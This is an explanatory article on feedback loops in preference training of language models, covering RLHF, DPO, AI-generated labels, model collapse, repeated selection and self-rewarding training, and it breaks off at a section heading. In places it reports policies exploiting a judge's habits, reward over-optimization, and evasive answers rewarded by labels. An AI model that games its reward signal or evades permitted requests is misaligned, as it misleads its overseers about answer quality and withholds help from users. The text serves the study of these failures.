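# Feedback loops in preference data generated by models and evaluators

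## How preference judgments train a model and where models now supply them

Preference data record which of two answers to a question someone judged to be better. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to tune a model's behaviour. They rely on comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. For years people made almost all of these judgments, but language models now make many of them too. Models also write the answers being compared, sort the datasets and advise the people who still rate by hand. This can create a feedback loop, in which what one model produces ends up in the data that trains the next. The evidence is mixed on whether such loops narrow what models learn and hide disagreement between people, or do little harm.

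### From a pair of answers to a tuned model

A language model first learns to continue text, much of it from the internet. If it is asked a question at that stage, it may well answer, but then continue with text that resembles the rest of a web page. Developers therefore train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. The classic method for training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF's contribution as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People's tastes also differ most in these areas.

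Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair with a label saying which answer a human rater prefers. The answers shown to the rater are called candidates. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown. Both candidates may be wrong. Some interfaces also let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-step scale, but developers usually discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred.

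To turn labels into numbers, developers use a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 0 gives an even split, and a gap of 3 gives 95 in 100. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result as 2 and 1. The formula doesn't account for who chose B in the other 27 comparisons, or whether they had something in common.

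A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each answer a single score. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs one number. The training error for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the error is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. The purpose of a reward model is to score answers that no rater has seen, which it can do after training on tens of thousands of pairs.

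The model in training is called the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this process finds text that scores well and reads badly, because the reward model is only a stand-in for people. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

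KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) states that under the best policy for this objective, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up with 73% of their combined probability at β = 1, which matches its share of the votes. With the weaker penalty of β = 0.2, the same mild preference gives it over 99%.

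Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts the same relation to express rewards in terms of the best policy: an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to one prompt, so that term cancels. The resulting error measure uses only the policy's new and old probabilities, so developers can train the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, DPO and training with a reward model aim at the same optimum. Because DPO fits the policy to the labels themselves, any bias in the labels passes directly into the policy.

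### Judgments from models

This mathematics is the same whether a person or a model supplies the label. A judge is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to give preference labels or scores, and its output is called AI feedback.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made AI feedback well known. The team kept human raters for helpfulness and replaced them with a model for harmlessness. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, following a short list of written principles, and fine-tuned it on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A judge model saw these as options A and B, along with one of 16 principles drawn at random, and the relative probability it gave each option became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the team mixed with 135,296 human ones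 on helpfulness.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than assistants tuned on human labels. The comparison was a little uneven, though, because these crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive answers, while the people who provided the older human labels were not. The team suspects those older labels rewarded evasiveness. Some models that trained for too long also added reassurances like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" when responding to most hostile prompts.

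Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made the more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one policy on human labels and a matching one on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large. In summarization, people preferred the AI-feedback policy 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time when comparing each with the fine-tuned starting model. In helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy.

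The judge agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, compared with an earlier estimate of 73 to 77% agreement between humans. The 78% figure probably overstates how well the judge matches people, because the team kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, which excluded the close calls where people differ. The experiment also measured which policy people prefer on average, and a policy could do well on that measure while giving a smaller range of answers than before.

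Developers use AI feedback mostly because it is cheap. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human one. Lambert puts the 2026 figures at under a cent for an AI label and a dollar or more for a human one. AI feedback is also fast, so a team that changes what it wants can edit the principles and relabel everything instead of commissioning new human labels.

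AI labels are also attractive because they are consistent, but their errors can be consistent too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but bias doesn't, and Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled set will not, in general, correct it. Developers still use human data, but the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public, according to Lambert.

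### One prompt, four points of entry

Suppose a user writes: "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a stain that was there when I moved in. What can I do?"

A model is involved from the first step because it writes the candidates. Candidate A is three sentences about finding the move-in photos and sending a letter. Candidate B opens with sympathy and lists eight steps. Both usually come from the policy or a closely related model, since developers generally find that preference data work best when they concern the sort of text the policy produces. The drawback is that raters can only choose from what the policy offers, so they can't favor a response that suggests calling the local tenants' association if the policy never writes one.

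A human rater or a judge model then compares the two responses and picks one, and that choice becomes the label. A judge model may also return a soft label, such as 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A.

The next step is curation, which means deciding whether the pair enters the training set. A model often makes this decision too. It may drop the pair because 0.6 is too close to call. It may score several answers to the prompt and keep the best one plus a random worse one, as was done for the public dataset UltraFeedback. Or it may send hard pairs to humans and the rest to a judge. Lee and colleagues used a similar filter in the Google experiment, where a language model helped choose which saved version of each policy to keep, including the policy trained on human feedback.

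Models' influence on preference judgments is least visible when it comes through human raters. The person rating the landlord pair may see a model's critique of both candidates or a label it suggests. Models also influence raters more subtly in longer conversations. When raters judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose, so their next question responds to something a model wrote.

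### What counts as a feedback loop

A feedback loop is an arrangement in which a model's outputs or verdicts affect the preference data later used to train it or its successors. There is a loop if the preference data used to train this line of models would change when the model was replaced with a different one and everything else, including the prompts and the raters, stayed the same.

By that test, even a single ordinary run of RLHF contains a feedback loop, since the starting model writes the candidate responses used to tune it. But an effect can compound only if the trained model influences another round of data, which closes the loop. Closed loops predate AI feedback and also occur with human feedback. Meta, for example, collected the human preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, by Lambert's count. In 2022, Bai and colleagues proposed a version without people, in which the preference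 model (their name for a reward model) would be continually updated with new AI feedback on the policy's latest answers. They remarked that this would "fully automate the process".

By contrast, the main Google experiment used one-off labelling by a stronger model. A large model labelled a fixed set of pairs and a much smaller policy learned from them, with no second round. Bias can still pass from the labeller to the policy this way. The summaries averaged 132 characters before preference tuning and 164 after tuning on AI feedback, a rise of 24%. Tuning on human feedback raised the average to 161, so a preference for length is not unique to AI labellers. If the tuned policy had then written the candidates for a second round, and that round had added another 24%, the average would have reached about 204. That further rise might not have happened, because a judge that always picks the longer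 answer would keep increasing the length, but one that prefers about 160 characters would not. With only one round, the bias stays at the size it had when the policy learned it.

One borderline case under this definition has a fixed judge and a changing policy. Lee and colleagues also tried this, dropping the reward model and having a judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trained. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, yet people preferred the tuned policy to the starting one 66% of the time. The loop is closed on the candidate side, because the policy being trained generates the answers that are scored. Because the judge's standard stays fixed, the policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots but cannot make them grow. They could grow if the developer used the tuned policy as the judge after every round, as in self-rewarding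 training.

A reward model trained once and then frozen does not quite create a feedback loop, since no new judgments enter after the first batch. But the policy's answers drift away from the reward model's training data, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. One remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them, which does create a feedback loop.

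The other borderline case is users' votes on a deployed model. Chatbots sometimes show two answers and ask which is better, and many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Humans supply all of these labels, but if the labels train the next version, there is still a closed loop, because the deployed model wrote everything the users could vote on. According to Lambert, the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures per request, and the company fine-tunes its models on which ones users select. Other developers use votes only to compare models, and votes that train nothing are not preference data under the definition. The distinction is less clear when the votes decide which version the team builds on. The winning version then writes the candidates for the next round, and if those candidates train its successor, the votes have closed a loop under the swap test.

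## What repeated selection does to a model's range of answers

Retraining a model on its own answers can narrow their range, with or without selection. If the developer uses the model's outputs unfiltered, rare answers disappear by chance. When people or a judge first pick the outputs they prefer, low-scoring answers become rarer each round, even with unlimited data.

### Loss without selection

Model collapse is the loss of the rarer parts of a distribution when developers train models repeatedly on model output. Suppose one answer in a thousand to the landlord question suggests calling the tenants' association. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 0.999^1000, or 37%, chance of missing that suggestion entirely. A successor that copied the sample exactly would never make the suggestion, and neither would any later model in the line. This loss comes from chance rather than anyone's preference.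 Another sample might have contained the suggestion two or three times, and its average share over many samples stays at one in a thousand. Larger samples therefore slow the loss, and fresh human text can restore the missing answers.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written professional biographies. For five more rounds, they trained it on new biographies it had written, without selecting the good ones. When each new biography began with 30 tokens (word fragments) of a human-written one, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 42% to 32%. When the model worked from three human examples instead, the score fell to 25%, about the score expected from guessing. The model got better at predicting its own training text in every round,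 so a developer who tracked only that measure would have seen steady improvement.

The team was mainly interested in bias, which they measured as the gap in how well the model recognised men's and women's professions. In the first version, the gap widened from 13.2 to 19.4. In the second, it peaked at 18.8 after two rounds and was back at 13.5 by the fifth. The early growth in bias came before the exam score had fallen far.

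### The selection update

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed how training on model-generated data changes when people select which outputs to keep. Their motivating example is JourneyDB, a public dataset of images that Midjourney users chose from sets of four and asked to enlarge. A model trained on JourneyDB learns only from the chosen images.

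In the mathematical version, the current model gives each answer x with probability p(x). It produces K candidates independently, and a person chooses one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's hidden score. With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer then trains the next model to imitate the chosen answers.

For x to be the pick, the model must first produce it, which it has K chances to do, and x must then win against the other K − 1 candidates. Its new probability is therefore

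p_next(x) = p(x) × average of [K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over the others)]

where the average runs over the other candidates that the model might have produced. The multiplier is always below K, so with two candidates no answer can more than double its share in one round. As K grows, the sum in the denominator approaches K times the model's average of exp(r). The K's cancel, leaving

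p_next(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) under p)

Answers that score above average become more common, and the rest become less common. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, so selection cannot introduce anything that the model never produces.

Repeating the large-K update t times gives probabilities proportional to p_start(x) × exp(t·r(x)). This is the formula for the best policy under ordinary reward tuning, with t in place of 1/β. Ten rounds of picking and imitating therefore have the same effect as one round of reward tuning with the weak penalty β = 0.1, even though the developer never trained a reward model. A single round changes the model less, since it corresponds to β = 1, but each round starts from the previous round's model, so the changes accumulate with no penalty for moving away from the original.

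The same formula explains why selection uses up variety. With large K, the new average of exp(r) equals the old average plus the variance of exp(r) divided by the old average. A model whose answers vary a lot in score has much to gain from selection, and a model whose answers all score the same has nothing to gain. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r_max)

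where r_max is the highest score within the starting model's reach. This is a lower bound, and it concerns exp(r) instead of r itself, so "reward rises in proportion to its variance" is a slight simplification. It is enough to show where the process ends. The average can never pass exp(r_max). If the variance stayed above some fixed level, the average would climb by at least a fixed amount every round and would eventually break through that ceiling. The variance must therefore shrink towards zero.

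Answers that tie for the top score keep their relative shares, so variety that doesn't affect the score survives. Exact ties are presumably rare in text, but the shares of nearly tied answers diverge slowly. At large K, an even split between two answers whose scores differ by 0.01 takes 100 rounds to become 73 to 27.

### A 60/40 preference over ten rounds

Suppose people prefer style A to style B 60% of the time, and a model starts by using each style equally often. The scores r(A) and r(B) then satisfy exp(r(A)) / exp(r(B)) = 3/2.

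Write b for B's share and take K = 2. Both candidates are in style B with probability b², and the pick is then certainly B. The pair is mixed with probability 2b(1 − b), and B wins 40% of those contests. So

b_next = b² + 0.4 × 2b(1 − b) = 0.8b + 0.2b²

Starting from 50%, B's share falls to 45%, 40%, 35% and 31%, and after ten rounds it is about 11%. With very large K, each round multiplies the odds of B against A by 2/3, so ten rounds take the odds from 1 to (2/3)^10 = 0.017, a share of 1.7%. The first of these rounds brings B to 40%, which equals its share of the votes. All the later loss comes from applying the same preference again to a model that already reflects it.

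These figures assume that everyone shares one score and chooses noisily, so that any given person picks B 40% of the time. The same votes could come from two camps, with 40% of people always picking B if they can and 60% always picking A. Which of these is true matters a great deal once there are more than two candidates:

| Candidates per choice | B after ten rounds, one shared score | B after ten rounds, two fixed camps |
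|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 4% | 32% |
| Very many | 1.7% | 40% |

With many candidates, people who prefer B can nearly always find a B to pick, so B keeps its share of the picks. With only two, they often have to choose between two A's. Adding candidates therefore speeds up the loss of B in the first population and prevents it in the second. Preference data usually consists of pairs, and with pairs the two populations produce identical results, so a developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether B's 40% is noise or a minority with settled tastes.

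### Mixing in reference data

Reference data, which come from a fixed source outside the loop, change the outcome. Suppose half of each round's training data is a fixed, equal mix of A and B, and the other half is picks made from very many candidates. When B's share of the model's output is b, its share of the picks is 2b/(2b + 3(1 − b)), which simplifies to 2b/(3 − b). B stops moving when

b = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2b/(3 − b)

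Multiplying out gives b² − 2.25b + 0.75 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 0.407, so B's share settles near 41% wherever it starts. If reference data make up only a tenth of each round, the condition becomes b = 0.05 + 1.8b/(3 − b), which simplifies to b² − 1.25b + 0.15 = 0, and B's share settles near 13%.

Reference data also limit how far selection can reduce a style's share of the training set. If they make up half of the set and half of them are in style B, B's share cannot fall below 25%. The share B settles at depends on the mix of styles in the reference data. If the fixed half had been 60% A and 40% B, exactly matching people's votes, B would have settled near 32%, because selection would have applied people's preference again, on top of data that already reflected it.

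Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this compromise. When the training data includes reference data, the average of exp(r) still ends higher than it started, and the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data. Their proof of the KL bound requires the ratio of picks to reference data to be below 1/(K − 1), so with four candidates, picks must make up less than a quarter of the training data. The half-and-half example settles despite breaking this condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

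One experiment tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the model was retrained on those. When the score was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. Although this score did not target any class, the class shares drifted further apart each round because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly even and the average score still rose before levelling off.

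### Calibration

A loop can also drift without a person or judge picking anything, if the model favours its most probable outputs. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of women in healthcare that don't show whether the women are nurses or doctors. Suppose two thirds of the training labels for these photographs are "nurse". A model that always outputs the most likely label will label every one of the women a nurse, and those labels then enter the next training set. Sampling labels in proportion to the data would instead keep the share of "nurse" labels at two thirds.

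Taori and Hashimoto call a training method calibrated, for a given trait, if the trait is about as common in the model's output as in its training data. Suppose the mismatch is at most δ whatever the training labels are, and does not grow as the dataset grows. If each round adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples to everything collected so far, the total drift from the human data never exceeds

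δ × (m + k)/m

If 80% of the new examples come from the model, the limit is 5δ, however many rounds the loop runs. A loop can therefore stay stable indefinitely with a minority of human data, provided the model copies its data faithfully. Selection by preference departs from that condition by design. In the 60/40 example with many candidates, the model's own output is 50% B but the picks are 40% B, a mismatch of ten percentage points in the first round.

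They tested the idea on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with the model writing 80% of the new text in each round. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count per completion rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theoretical limit. The team thinks this is because beam search isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. Overtraining the model until it nearly memorised its data lowered the final count to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text, so that fix is mainly useful as a test of the theory.

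### Tastes that follow the model

The score has stayed fixed so far, but Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let it change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They describe each answer by a list of features and users' taste as a direction in the space of those features. An answer scores higher the better it matches that direction. After each round, taste shifts part of the way towards the average of the model's current answers. Whether people's standards really shift like this is an empirical question.

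If the score is fixed, repeated selection ends with the answer people liked best at the start. But if users' tastes change and there is no reference data, the process can end with any single answer. The model then produces only that answer, and users want no other. Approval ratings would be excellent, so no one could tell from them that a different start would have led to a different answer.

The proof that an early lead locks in covers only an answer that already dominates. If the answers have no features in common, the leader must start with more than 87.5% of the output, and users' taste must already be close to it. The team's experiments on CIFAR-10 start from a weaker position. Airplanes were about 10% of the output, but users' taste pointed entirely at airplanes, and after 20 rounds airplanes made up over 95%. When the taste started at cats, the output shifted to cats instead. However,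 taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so the starting taste still carried 82% of the weight at the end. The main runs therefore nearly repeat the fixed-score result. The team reports that when tastes moved faster, the speed of the shift changed but the output still locked in.

Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough reference data, the loop has a single stable outcome and reaches it from any starting point. If users prefer a perfectly matching answer to an unrelated one 60% of the time, their picks can make up at most 3.7% of each round's data for the proof to apply. At the much stronger preference used in the experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. Picks made up one part in ten of the experiments' data, and the classes still stayed close to even from both starting tastes. The proof therefore does not cover the experiments, but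 their results suggest that far less reference data may be enough in practice.

The choice of reference data mattered as well as the amount. The team wanted each of four image classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When evenly spread real photographs made up half of each round's data, all four fell short, ending at 5.9% to 7.7%. When the team tilted the reference data towards those classes, all four met the target, ending at 8.4% to 11.3%, even though real photographs made up only a third of the data. This is encouraging for developers who have little human data, but they have to know in advance which answers they want to protect.

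### Several models, and users who opt out

When models also train on one another's output, a developer's own selection can work against its purpose. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, give an example in which a text model writes captions, an image model draws from them, and each trains on the other's output. Two numbers describe the captions, and users care only about the first. Extra human selection directly raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The image model mixes the two, and after the effects have passed back and forth between the models, each unit of the second number adds 1.5 to the first. Lowering the second number by 1 therefore takes 1.5 from the first, for a net change of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so users get a worse result even though each selection was sensible.

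With those numbers the loop would never settle, because one component of the captions grows by a factor of 1.64 on every pass. But a weaker link between the models can produce the same reversal in a loop that does settle, so the argument still holds.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, one model's users liked warm colours and the other's liked cool ones. Adding 2,000 selected images per round to the warm model's data raised its users' score when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, and lowered it when the share was higher. This reversal is easier to explain than the caption example, because much of the added "selected" data then came from a model tuned to the opposite taste. A test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, where one copy summarised articles and another paraphrased short texts, showed no reversal, and each copy's score on its own task hardly changed.

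People can also narrow a model's output without choosing between answers. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who each want a text that matches their taste, represented as a point on a line. Explaining that taste to the AI takes effort, so users near the average accept the default text and users further out explain theirs only partly. The finished texts are therefore closer to the middle, on average, than the users' tastes. Those texts then train the next AI. If everyone uses the AI, explaining takes the same effort in every round, and all tastes fall within a fixed range, the output becomes completely uniform after a finite number of rounds, even if the AI makes no errors.

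If users can instead do the work themselves with a fixed amount of effort, they leave once the AI's text is too far from what they want, and their own writing puts variety back into the training data. Castro and colleagues prove that the variance of the output then stays above a positive floor when tastes follow a bell curve. In their simulations, the variance falls, rebounds as people with unusual tastes leave, and falls again when the AI improves and they return. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much effort the work takes. If tastes have a standard deviation of 1 and doing the work alone takes 2 units of effort, everyone more than 1.41 from the average, about 16% of users, would leave a fully uniform AI. At 10 units, about 0.16% would leave.

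This safeguard works only if the developer still collects what people write after they leave. People who give up on a chatbot usually stop voting on its answers too, so the preference data used to train the next version come from those who were content to stay.

### How far the results reach

The algebra of the selection update applies to any set of probabilities, including a language model's probabilities over answers to one prompt. In a model of any size, repeated selection will push an answer preferred 40% of the time well below 40% of the output under three conditions, all of which real training departs from: the score stays the same, the next model reproduces the selected answers exactly, and no other data come in.

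The theory largely leaves out prompts. Ferbach and colleagues follow a single distribution of outputs, and Taori and Hashimoto assume that the questions stay the same while the answers change. A language model has a different distribution of answers for each prompt, and what it learns from one carries over to others. Selecting brisk answers about landlords might make its medical answers brisk as well, which would spread the narrowing further than the formula predicts. Carry-over could also restore a style that had disappeared for one prompt but survived for others. None of these proofs covers the case where the answers users get change the questions they ask.

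Exact copying is also an idealization, because a finite sample of picks loses rare answers by chance as well as by selection. Model collapse and selection can therefore act together. These loops imitate only the chosen answers, whereas developers who train on preference pairs also use the rejected ones. The match with reward tuning holds for the ideal optimum with many candidates, and a real training run may stop well short of that optimum. However, a single round of tuning with a penalty of β = 0.1 can have the same effect as ten rounds of these loops, and it can cause preference collapse, in which a minority's preferred answer almost disappears.

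Developers of large models may also change the prompts, raters and instructions between rounds, which violates the assumption that the score stays the same. Meta collected new human judgments in each of the 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, so the stages did not simply repeat the same selection.

In the selection experiments, a classifier or a formula made the choices instead of a person, and most of the outputs were small pictures in ten classes. The text experiments used GPT-2 and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The findings about lock-in around an early lead, selection that backfires between models, and variety that recovers when users leave therefore apply to large language models only by analogy, as do the specific speeds and percentages, including the 11% and 41% in the worked example. The advice to keep some outside data in every round is better supported, because the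 minimum it sets follows from the arithmetic of mixing, as long as the model reproduces its training data reasonably well.

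## Training a model on its own verdicts, and the collapse of reward signals

In self-rewarding training, the model being tuned also judges its own answers, so each update can change both its answers and its standards. Ideally, writing and judging improve together, but a mistake in judging could shape the next model's answers and also make that model a worse judge.

### One model as writer and judge

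Later work mostly builds on the method Yuan, Pang and colleagues described in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model, on two small datasets. The first held 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset. The second held 1,630 example evaluations of answers, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote these evaluations, and the team kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters did.

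Each round of self-rewarding then had four steps:

1. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four candidates for each prompt.
3. The same model scored every candidate three times against five criteria, and the team averaged the scores.
4. The candidates with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair, unless they tied, and the team tuned the model on these pairs with DPO.

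The tuned model then wrote and scored the candidates for the next round. The team ran two rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

GPT-4 did most of the judging. On 256 test prompts, it preferred the model from the first round to its predecessor 55.5% of the time and the predecessor 11.7% of the time; the rest were ties. The second round brought a similar gain, 47.7% to 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. In a small human check, three of the paper's authors compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and their majority votes also favoured the later rounds.

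Answers became 42% longer in the first round and another 64% longer in the second. The team notes that length is known to correlate with higher quality estimates, so length may explain part of the gain. Scores on tests with fixed right answers mostly stayed level or declined, and accuracy on hard science questions fell from 57.5% to 53.1% over the two rounds.

The model also became a slightly better judge over the two self-rewarding rounds. When fine-tuned only to answer prompts, it ranked pairs of answers as humans did 65.1% of the time. This rose to 78.7% with the judging examples added, then to 80.4% and 81.7% after those rounds. The judging examples, which had been checked against human rankings, therefore account for 13.6 points of the improvement and self-training for 3. The test used answers written by people, so it shows that the model could still judge human writing, but not how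 well it judged its own latest answers, which the loop depends on.

### Four faults that can look alike

Reward-model collapse means a reward signal no longer separates better answers from worse ones. At least four faults can cause or resemble this collapse, and each needs a different fix.

| Fault | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Converged pairs | The preferred and rejected answers become nearly the same | A fixed outside judge also finds little difference within the pairs, but the model still gives a deliberately bad answer a low score |
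| Flat scores | The scorer gives almost every answer the same mark | The outside judge finds clear differences between answers that the scorer marks as equal |
| Over-optimization | The policy moves beyond the answers its reward model was trained on | The score rises while people's ratings fall, yet the reward model still agrees with people about the starting model's answers |
| Exploited habits | The policy learns a trick that the judge rewards | Adding the trick to an old answer raises its score, although the answer is no better |

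All four tests need people, a fixed judge, or an answer of known quality for comparison. The training score alone is not enough, because it rises under both over-optimization and exploited habits, just as it does when answers improve. These two faults are easy to confuse and can occur together. An over-optimized reward model goes wrong on unfamiliar answers, so new labels for those answers help. A judge with an exploitable habit can also go wrong on familiar answers if they contain something that exploits it.

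### When the two answers converge

DPO makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. For one pair, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

β × (1 − s) × [gradient of log π(preferred) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

Here π(preferred) is the probability the policy gives to the preferred answer, and the gradient is the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The number s is the Bradley-Terry probability of the label under the rewards the policy currently implies. At the start of a round the policy hasn't changed yet, so s is 0.5 and the factor in front is β/2. The bracket determines what the model learns, and its two gradients nearly cancel if the two answers are almost the same.

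Suppose each answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The bracket then equals the difference between the two answers' features. If two answers about the landlord differ only in that one has eight steps and the other has three, the model can learn only about the number of steps from that pair, and it would learn nothing if both had eight.

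Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prove a more general version. They represent each answer by the list of numbers, h, that the model computes for it internally, and show that

size of the bracket ≤ C × distance between h(preferred) and h(rejected)

where C is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the distance goes to zero, the update vanishes too, provided C does not keep growing from round to round.

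In self-rewarding training, the current model generates both the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair. Tuning makes its bad answers rarer, so the worst of several candidates improves along with the best. In one experiment, researchers ran four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4o-mini to score both answers in each pair. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two grew more alike.

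The results look more like a slowdown than the collapse of training the paper describes. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 6.0% before the first round to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the next four rounds. Scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench peaked in the third round and slipped slightly in the fourth. GPT-4o judged all three benchmarks, and the experiment ended too early to show whether progress would stop.

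Wang and colleagues' remedy takes rejected answers from an old model and preferred answers from a newer one. For each prompt, the current model and the original fine-tuned model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The original model's worst answer becomes the rejected one, unless one of the current model's answers scores as low or lower. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred answer, it replaces it. The team then tunes the current model again on the improved pairs to complete the round.

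Each round therefore trains the model twice, and the team compared two such rounds with four ordinary ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4%, against 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers, which alone gave 29.1% over four rounds. The advantage was much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, at 33.7% against 32.9%, so converging pairs may have held the larger model back less. In a separate test on the 8B model, both methods improved when a 13-billion-parameter outside judge replaced the model's own verdicts, though this requires running a second model.

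### Flat scores and over-optimization

Flat scores were a problem for self-rewarding from the start. Yuan and colleagues found that many answers received a 4 out of 5, and they discarded some of the judging examples with the most common score. They also found that the model's verdicts matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when the scoring instructions built up the score one point at a time, but on only 26.6% when the instructions asked it to pick one of five quality levels. Random guessing without ties would get about half the pairs right, so many of the misses were probably ties.

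Equal scores also give reinforcement learning no signal. Many current methods compare each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so when the scores are equal, every difference is zero. Nearly equal scores can be worse, because these methods commonly also divide by the spread of the group's scores. Scores of 4.01 and 3.99 then change the model as much as scores of 5 and 3, and the model may learn from noise.

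*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a related case in training a model to predict what a computer would display after a command, a tap or a search. One recorded session contains many screens, so it can supply many training examples. When the team used several from each session, the examples shared long openings and training quickly collapsed. The team relates this to a known failure in which the variance of the rewards disappears. Taking only one example from each session solved the problem, which suggests that the choice of examples caused it rather than the judge.

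Over-optimization can happen even when the scores are well spread. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score, while the answers satisfy people's real preferences better only for a while and then often get worse. Suppose the reward model for the landlord question learned from answers with three to eight steps, and raters liked the longer ones. It may give an even higher score to an answer with forty steps, although no rater has seen such an answer and few would read it.

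Paying people to rate answers throughout training is expensive, so researchers often simulate the raters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the pairs of answers used to train a smaller reward model. Researchers then tune the policy on the smaller model's scores and track the scores from both models. Over-optimization begins when the gold score starts to fall while the smaller model's score keeps rising.

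In simulations of this kind, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation because each new reward model matched the gold reward model better. The gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was most robust, but it left less room for optimisation.

Repetition worked there because the gold model stayed outside the loop and never changed. A self-rewarding model also labels its latest answers each round, but the training that produced those answers has altered its judgment, so the fresh labels can't correct over-optimization in the same way.

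### Self-praise that raised the score

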